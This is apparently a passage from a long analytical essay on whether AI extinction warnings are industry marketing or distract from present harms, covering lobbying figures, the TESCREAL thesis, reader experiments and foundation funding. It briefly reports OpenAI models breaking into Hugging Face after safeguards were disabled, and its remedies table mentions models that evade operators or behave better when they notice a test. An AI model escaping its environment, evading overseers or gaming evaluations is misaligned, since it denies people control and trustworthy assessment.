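The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because American courts generally require more than evidence that competitors said or did similar things. Altman's reply also differed from Amodei's proposal, since Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs don't claim that the danger is fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through private agreements.

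Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with the cartel theory. He asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about what regulation would do, it wouldn't protect anyone's market.

### Where the money goes

Some AI companies are spending money to stop rules, whereas companies that wanted rules to protect them from competition should be spending it to get them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that political funds backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm were trying to block state AI laws and punish the legislators who proposed them. In 2024 OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have applied only to the largest models and so spared most start-ups.

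This counts against the idea that the whole industry is using fear to obtain strict regulation. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would suit many of the companies. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaign Legal Center counts $180 million in gifts to election groups from AI developers, executives and investors. That total therefore probably includes money for opposing sides.

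Spending on lobbying has grown too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent 61% more on lobbying between July and September than in the same months of 2025. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives figures for individual companies in the first half of the year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's figures for the third quarter.

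| Who paid | For what | Amount | When | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers, executives and investors | election groups | over $180 million | before the 2026 midterms | Campaign Legal Center |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | federal lobbying | about $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | POGO |
| Meta | federal lobbying | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Gold |
| Google | federal lobbying | about $6.5 million | January–June 2026 | digi.no |
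| Microsoft | federal lobbying | about $5 million | January–June 2026 | digi.no |
| Anthropic | federal lobbying | $3.53 million | January–June 2026 | digi.no |
| OpenAI | federal lobbying | $2.22 million | January–June 2026 | digi.no |
| Elon Musk | founding gift to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | 2015 | Techdirt |
| Musk Foundation | the Future of Life Institute | €3.5 million | 2021 | Techdirt |

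Anthropic, the company that warns most, nearly tripled its lobbying spending and outspent OpenAI, as the cartel theory would predict. But Meta, which has said far less about extinction, spent more in three months than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in six. The totals also don't show what the companies lobbied for, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He is exaggerating. Besides Anthropic's $20 million, the cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021 was worth more than half a billion dollars at the time, nearly three times the election total. (Techdirt puts the institute's budget that year at €4 million, which evidently excludes the donation.) However, American charities can't pay for election campaigns and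 can do only a limited amount of lobbying.

Weiss-Blatt calls the campaigners' side "panic as a business", because some of them earn their living from fear of AI. This applies the claim about companies' motives to charities, and it has the same weakness, because people can also earn a living from a real problem, as the staff of cancer charities do.

### What the word "hype" leaves out

Writers on the left disagree about the advertising argument. The day after Seymour's article appeared, Leigh Phillips argued in Jacobin (*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, 2026) that the hype and the danger are both real, and that organised labour and government regulation should confront the danger together.

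Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object to the project of exposing hype. Calling something hype is a technical complaint that a product can't do what its seller promises. They think this misses what AI is useful for, and to whom. For example, the US State Department has used AI to search social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions it dislikes. Such a system is bound to pick out some of the wrong people. But if officials want more deportations and want everyone else to keep quiet, the mistakes help them, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

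Blix and Glimmer agree that claims about AI replacing workers are a kind of advertising, but the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, and workers hear it as a threat. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and a chatbot produces a worse version for $5. The client keeps the translator but offers her $50 to correct the chatbot's version. Her pay has halved, even though the chatbot can't do her job. Blix and Glimmer compare this to cheap furniture, which took over much of the market without being as good as what it replaced. Proving that every extinction warning was a marketing trick would not help the translator.

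Exposing hype is more useful than some critics allow. A translator can bargain better if her client knows how bad the chatbot's version is, and an employer who learns that the AI product it bought is useless may hire people back. But the client may know exactly how bad the chatbot's version is and still choose it because it is cheaper.

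## The argument that extinction talk crowds out present harms

Most critics who call extinction warnings a "distraction" mean that they draw attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. The warnings could do this damage whatever the motives behind them, even when they come from people with nothing to sell. Ball thinks Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith, but he still takes up a suggestion from the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe that such claims may create a "convenient smokescreen" for real dangers, intentionally or not.

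### What the critics wrote

Four researchers who had written about the dangers of language models replied within days to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for watermarks on synthetic media, but objected to its focus on imaginary "powerful digital minds". The researchers said the letter ignored harms that had already begun: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

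In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), which objects to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial gives two main reasons. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which suits the companies and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

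Emily Bender, one of the four who answered the pause letter, developed the argument with Alex Hanna in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They had already made it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, where they named wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers. In the KQED interview, Bender also complained about "citations to the future", meaning excusing what AI does badly today by promising what it will do later. Nobody accepts a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will do 50. Shoppers can judge a product by what it does now, but regulators can't always do that. They have to judge a chemical plant by what it might do, preferably before it is built.

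In September 2026 Lennard also argued that the timing of the warnings was suspicious, because chief executives were talking about extinction just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But Coxon started that round of warnings, and the executives spoke up after him. Opposition to data centres had also been growing for months, so a warning at almost any time that year would have looked suspicious.

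### Three documented cases

Some of the harms on these lists are easy to document. Bender and Hanna give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches worth about $3,800. Software had wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry image from the shop's camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

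In *Race and Gender*, Gebru mentions that programs that analyse faces have much higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. In the best-known test, which she and Joy Buolamwini published in 2018, the worst of three commercial programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 34.7% of the time. None of the three got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong more than 0.8% of the time. The study shows that a program can look accurate on average and still be unreliable for one group, but it doesn't explain Williams's arrest, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect.

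Gebru and colleagues also mentioned workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output. Mophat Okinyi did related work in Kenya for Sama, a contractor that labelled text so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise abuse. He read up to 700 passages a day, many of them about sexual violence, and said the work changed him and ended his marriage. TIME reported in 2023 that Sama's labellers on the project took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama replied that the $12.50 had to cover all its costs.

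The third case is deepfake pornography. In September 2023, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys they knew had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into nude pictures. About 20 girls complained, the youngest aged 11. The next year a court gave 15 children a year's probation.

### The argument in four premises

The critics rarely set out the whole argument. It needs four premises:

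1. Public attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. That share comes from present harms, and not from sport, celebrity gossip or other news.
4. Present harms have the better claim to it.

The first three are claims of fact, which researchers can check by looking at what people read, fund and legislate about. The fourth is a moral claim, so someone could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

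Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They are right about worrying, but premise 1 requires only the kind of limit that prevents a Senate committee from holding two hearings in the same room at the same time.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases investment, puts executives at the centre of policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. They answer that investment could support work on both kinds of problem, and that ChatGPT explains the boom more simply. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.)

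Their version of the argument lacks a necessary moral premise. Neglecting present harms counts as distraction only if they deserve more attention than the risk of extinction. For example, a patient who forgets his sprained ankle when the doctor finds a tumour has not been distracted, because the tumour matters more.

### Certain harm and uncertain catastrophe

The case for premise 4 is that present harms are certain. Williams spent a night in a cell, and the remedy was fairly obvious. Nobody can identify a victim of superintelligence or show that any proposed remedy would work.

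The case against it is about size. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would certainly save 1,000 people, perhaps by removing dangerous medical software from hospitals. The second would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.999%. With eight billion people alive, the second would save on average

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives,

which is 80 times as many. The first programme would come out ahead only if the second reduced the chance of extinction by less than one in eight million.

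This calculation is hard to trust because nobody knows how much any programme would reduce the risk. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the second programme would save 80 lives on average and the first would be much better. The second programme might even lead to more deaths if its research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Some people also reject reasoning from tiny probabilities. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls someone saying that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made it the most important problem in the world, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that hardly anyone rearranges their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Most people who work on AI risk think the danger is considerable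 and close, and philosophers tend to treat the tiny-probability argument as a paradox to escape.

Brennan is right about people like Hubinger, whose estimate was far from tiny. But a single person or programme can usually change even a large risk only slightly, as in the example, so Gebru's objection applies again when that person or programme decides what to do. The same objection would apply equally to voting, though, which most people don't think is ridiculous.

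A different objection is that counting lives leaves out what was wrong with Williams's arrest. He lost 30 hours, which would be negligible in any sum that includes eight billion deaths. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes this complaint about extinction warnings in general, arguing that bias and privacy start to look trivial next to annihilation. But the police owed Williams an apology and compensation however many people they could have helped by spending the money elsewhere, and a judge who dropped his case to work on a larger problem would be acting wrongly. This is the best argument for premise 4, but it concerns what the police owe Williams and doesn't settle what a newspaper should put on its front page.

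Price and Connelly approach the question by considering how much harm a mistake could do. Emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they rarely send home someone with a serious heart problem. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a crude upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

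It is unclear how to apply that limit, because one flight could mean a new model, a year or the whole century. Their general point doesn't depend on the number. An editor who wants to dismiss a danger to everyone needs strong evidence that it is extremely unlikely, and Nature's editors didn't have any. But an editor who accepts this still has to decide how much space to give the danger.

Premise 4 fails as a general rule because a big enough chance of catastrophe can outweigh a certain but smaller harm. It can still be true when deciding how to spend a particular hour or dollar. The first audit of a police force's facial recognition software will probably do more good than the thousandth opinion column about extinction, even if extinction is the bigger problem. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* similarly advised policymakers and researchers in 2025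 to spend most of their time on more urgent risks without dismissing the existential one. How to divide the time depends on how near the danger is, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

### Who is harmed, and who defines "risk"

Present harms fall mostly on people with little power to prevent them. Most of the known victims of false facial recognition matches by American police are Black, and Okinyi was in no position to negotiate with OpenAI. Extinction would kill chief executives too, which may partly explain why rich people find it so interesting. But most of the people it would kill are not rich, and they have had even less say than Okinyi in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

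Gebru and colleagues wanted the people whom AI affects most to have a voice in the debate, including artists, gig workers and immigrants who face "digital border walls". They thought neither technology executives nor academics enjoying an "AI summer" should decide for those people. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives. This is a fair answer to the charge that executives run the whole discussion, but it doesn't address Gebru and colleagues' concern, because the general public couldn't sign.

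The choice of definition can also exclude people. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), if "AI safety" came to mean only preventing catastrophes, specialists in present harms would lose their place in political discussions of safety, and companies could talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

Even the definition of "existential risk" can be disputed. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humans survived but could never develop into "posthumanity", a far more capable successor to our species. Many people would call that future acceptable, or good. Most public warnings are about death or loss of control, though, so this objection applies more to the philosophy behind them than to the warnings themselves.

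Far more Americans worry about misinformation and privacy than about extinction, so if ordinary people set the agenda, they would probably put present harms first. But enough of them fear extinction that it would still be on the agenda.

The critics also think the usual vocabulary hides who is responsible. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, journalists wrote that AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Mitchell blamed the company's poor security. The criticism is fair, but people who fear extinction don't always use this language; Coxon, for example, blamed the companies.

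### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Émile Torres also claim that the extinction story carries an ideology. In a 2024 paper, they asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically anything a person can. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements, which they named TESCREAL after the movements' initials. The table is based on the descriptions Torres gave at the Truthdig event and those Brennan gives in reply.

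| Letters | Movement | Central idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| E | Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, with hopes of settling space |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superhuman machines will arrive fairly soon and transform the world |
| C | Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
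| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the historical part of the thesis. The first wave of eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, which aimed to surpass humanity instead of merely improving it. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL movements in a second wave, which began once genetic engineering offered changes within a single generation. They argue that discriminatory attitudes have survived in these movements, citing, among other evidence,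 a preoccupation with IQ and leading members' support for the work of Charles Murray, whom many accuse of scientific racism.

Gebru and Torres connect this history to the charge of distraction. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. On this view, hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse are part of the same project, because both make AGI seem like the most important thing in the world.

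A common reply is that the TESCREAL thesis relies on guilt by association. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* imagines an opponent of democracy who groups democracy with fascism and communism as "Demotism", then points to the death toll. It also objects that the thesis treats eugenics like a virus that infects any movement whose members once mixed with a eugenicist's followers.

This is a convincing answer to the historical argument. Galton also invented the statistical idea of correlation, and researchers now use it to detect the kind of discrimination he would have approved of. But the answer doesn't address the claim about present attitudes, which could be true whatever the history. A few quotations from leading figures can't show how common those attitudes are. That would require a survey comparing effective altruists and rationalists with similar people outside the movements.

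Brennan's main objection is that the TESCREAL label groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Brennan finds the label somewhat useful because the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that AI will largely determine the future. But it is a mistake to infer that someone who holds one of the seven views holds the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

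Torres accuses longtermists of thinking that the worst part of extinction would be that trillions of people would never be born, and of being willing to neglect people alive today for their sake. Brennan answers that climate policy also involves sacrifices for the unborn. Warnings about extinction don't depend on longtermism, since the calculation above counted only people already alive.

Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so wants much the same from AI companies as Yudkowsky does. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual. Whatever their philosophy, people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and people who don't will worry more about something else.

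The most useful argument in the 2024 paper doesn't depend on eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Nobody could list everything that would need checking. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree, and would add that the untested system might be clever enough to resist correction.

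### Shared causes and remedies

The two groups also largely agree on why companies take risks. Gebru and colleagues blamed "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and Coxon blamed a race between companies. Many of their remedies overlap. The pause letter called for audits, liability when AI causes harm, and watermarks, which Gebru and colleagues had already proposed.

| Remedy | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control | Where it falls short |
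| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Finds a face-matching program that fails dark-skinned women | Finds a model that evades its operators | A capable model may notice the test and behave better |
| Liability | Makes whoever caused a wrongful arrest pay for it | Makes a company pay when its model breaks into someone's computers | Nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Disclosure | Shows whose work a company took for training | Reveals escapes and near misses | Detailed designs could help others build dangerous systems |

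The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the two concerns can overlap. People who worry about negligent companies and people who worry about uncontrollable machines could both support a law requiring secure test environments, though they would disagree about whether it is enough. Some other remedies would address only one of the concerns. A limit on the size of new models would not have helped Williams, and a ban on face matching by police would not stop a superintelligence.

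Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Chan works on both technical and social problems in AI safety. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser in the Biden White House, was among the specialists who called in 2023 for urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future ones, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Stephen Cave, who studied the public's hopes and fears about AI, co-wrote a 2019 article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns.

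Fewer researchers work across AI safety and AI ethics than the overlap between the fields would suggest. "Safety" here means mostly work on controlling AI, and "ethics" mostly work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. Yet the camps often study similar things under different names. For example, "transparency" in ethics research and "interpretability" in safety research both concern why a system did what it did.

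The gap may be a little narrower than these figures imply, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. But a single keyword was enough to count, so many of them may have done little work that combined the two.

### Turning "distraction" around

A campaigner against superintelligence could use the same four premises, with "extinction" and "present harms" swapped, to conclude that stories about copyright are a distraction. Only the fourth premise would change in kind, because it would give priority to the largest possible harm instead of to harms that are certain. So calling something a distraction doesn't show that it matters less, and the critic has to argue for that separately.

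Present harms also compete with one another for coverage. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter wrote in 2023 that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day, roughly as much as 1,200 American households. An article about that water use could have been about wrongful arrests instead. Critics of extinction talk don't call such an article a distraction, presumably because they think both subjects deserve coverage. People who take extinction seriously can argue that it deserves coverage too.

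Opponents of regulation, such as Sriram Krishnan, also call extinction warnings a distraction. Obsolete suggests that if people who fear extinction lost their influence, those who want AI to move faster would gain more of an opening than researchers on present harms. If critics discredited the extinction warnings, attention might therefore shift to people who oppose rules on both extinction risk and present harms.

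## Measuring displacement in minds, news, money and law

The four-premise argument depends on the testable claim that extinction talk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. This could be true in one area and false in another. An editor might drop a story on deepfakes to make room for one on extinction, but people who read the extinction story may still be just as worried about deepfakes, and a foundation may keep funding deepfake research. So evidence about readers can't show whether displacement happened in newsrooms, foundations or legislatures.

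### Minds

The best evidence is about readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. Depending on the study, they rated whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it was within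 ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings, presumably compared with the control group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance, so the table gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

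| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
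| Present harms would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction talk distracts readers, their ratings of present harms should fall. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only one of those increases is statistically significant after the adjustment. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the paper's best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed significance. It didn't reappear in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. But Study 3 had no British participants, so a small effect in Britain is still possible. The headlines in Study 2 also seemed to make people think present harms more likely, which would offset some of the drop.

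These experiments have three limits. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, and weeks of coverage might do more.

The ratings also measured only stated worry. A participant could give both kinds of harm an eight out of ten, whereas someone with $50 to donate has to choose how to divide it between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected answers about a petition for responsible AI development, but their article uses only the ratings to test for distraction.

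Finally, the study did not take a story about present harms away from any participant to make room for one about extinction. Displacement may happen that way in a real newspaper. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the long-term discussion is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

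### The finite pool of worry

An older theory predicts the opposite of what Hoes and Gilardi found. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to the environment, people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Earlier research had linked the 2008 recession to growing doubts about climate change. Covid was then a much harder test of the hypothesis, because it frightened nearly everybody at once.

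For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people took climate change as seriously as before. The fourth, its seriousness for their own families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% thought Covid was.

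Yet people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% afterwards. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change as Covid spread in the spring of 2020.

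Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who helped develop the finite pool of worry hypothesis, was a co-author. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence mixed and mentions research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

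Fear of superintelligent AI is probably less likely to displace worry about AI's present harms than Covid was to displace worry about climate change. A virus gives people no new reason to fear a warming climate, but someone who hears that AI companies can't control their models may also trust those companies less with children's data. Study 1's participants became slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause present harms. Attention can still be displaced, because people can't spend the time they use to read about Coxon reading about anything else.

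### When people have to choose

Campaigners have tested the themes against each other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

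Messages about jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test's designers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand rules that would reduce AI's risks, including the risk of extinction. They write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to lose. However, the result does support their recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and children.

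A forced choice always ranks one theme last, even if all six would work. Each theme also had only three messages, which is very few. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written line about extinction could have done the same for that theme. The results are also opinions about messages, collected eleven months before Coxon's thread, and nobody counted letters to Congress.

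Still, if people choose jobs over extinction as an issue when asked to pick between them, campaigns about extinction are unlikely to be taking many petition signatures away from campaigns about jobs. If campaigners follow the paper's advice, people who fear extinction will spend their money and working hours on campaigns about unemployment and children's safety, which is close to the opposite of displacement.

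### News

Displacement is most plausible in newsrooms, because their space and staff are limited. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk based a theory on such limits in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which describes newspapers, broadcasters, legislatures, courts and foundations as "public arenas", each with a carrying capacity. A front page has room for a handful of stories, and a committee has a fixed number of days for hearings. The supply of harmful conditions is practically endless, so the number of recognised problems depends on how much room the arenas have rather than how much harm there is.

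In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, problems compete for limited room in public arenas. A problem is more likely to win if it is dramatic, novel or a good fit with what powerful people already care about. The arenas also influence one another, so a problem on the front page is more likely to get a hearing. Downs thought that attention to an issue followed a natural cycle, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk thought that a problem's rise and fall depended largely on its competitors.

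In the model, rival definitions of the same problem also compete. Editors, for example, had to decide whether the Hugging Face break-in was a story about escaping machines or about poor security. A newspaper could therefore publish as many stories about AI incidents as before while telling readers less about negligence.

The model can't predict which stories will lose coverage. An extinction story might displace a report on facial recognition, but it might equally displace one on a phone launch or a football transfer. It could even lead to more reporting on subjects like facial recognition, because an editor who decides that AI is the story of the month may hire a second AI reporter, who will need other stories to cover after the interviews with Coxon.

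Nobody seems to have counted news stories about jobs, children, data centres and deepfakes before and after 8 September 2026. The closest substitute for a count is the impression of people who follow the field. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the debate over slowing AI down "dominated" American technology policy that month. But the roundup also covers a ruling on Google's advertising business, the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and a batch of California technology bills. It is a digest for specialists, so it can't show what general newspapers dropped.

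A count would be fairly easy but could easily mislead. These invented figures are for a newspaper in the month before the thread and in two possible versions of the month after it.

| Stories about | Before | After, nothing displaced | After, present harms displaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Present harms | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Products and business | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| All AI stories | 100 | 140 | 115 |
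| Share on present harms | 60% | 43% | 30% |

The share of stories about present harms falls in both versions, but the number falls only in the second. A researcher who reports only shares would find displacement almost regardless of what happened.

The return to school in September and the midterm elections, in which data centres were an issue, also affected the news that autumn. A good study would compare the eight weeks before and after the thread with the same weeks of 2025. It would also compare outlets that covered Coxon heavily with outlets that barely mentioned him. If the number of deepfake stories fell only in the outlets that covered him heavily, displacement would be the most likely explanation. Coders should record where each story ran, because moving a story from the front page to page 14 is also a kind of displacement.

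Researchers could study audiences with the method used for climate change by Spisak and colleagues, who examined all the links Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly during the wildfires of autumn 2020 and then fell again, so a new disaster can revive attention, but perhaps not for long.

Search data suggest that stories about present harms can prompt more people to look up regulation than extinction warnings do. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. That was a year before Coxon's warning, which far more people heard.

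### Money

Research on extinction risk from AI and research on AI's present harms mostly depend on different donors. In the United States, the Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of groups that work on present harms. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away much of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune and is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI. Its grants to alignment laboratories reduce the funding of Timnit Gebru's institute only if the money would otherwise have gone there.

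If talk of extinction was going to drive away the donors that Gebru's side relies on, they should have started leaving after the spring of 2023. In three cases, a foundation that gave a group a grant in 2021 gave it another in 2023.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Change per year of funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000 to $443,000 |
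| Ford to DAIR, Gebru's institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000 to $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000 to $175,000 |

All three went up. These are only a few grants, and foundations often decide on funding months in advance. But larger commitments followed. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 another group of ten, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years. Work on catastrophic risk also grew. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research.

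So neither side's funding visibly fell as the other's rose. That doesn't rule out displacement, because the present-harms groups might have grown even faster without the 2023 warnings. But the warnings may also have helped those groups by persuading foundations that AI was too important to leave to Open Philanthropy. To find out, researchers would need to classify every AI grant by purpose and year, and preferably ask the programme officers what else they had considered funding.

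Displacement is more plausible where a single institution funds both kinds of work. Britain's government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which was a loss for work on one present harm. But the institute also got a new team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include child abuse images, so the government was partly shifting attention from one present harm to another.

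In America, both kinds of work lost official support at the same time. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from what it expected of its research partners.

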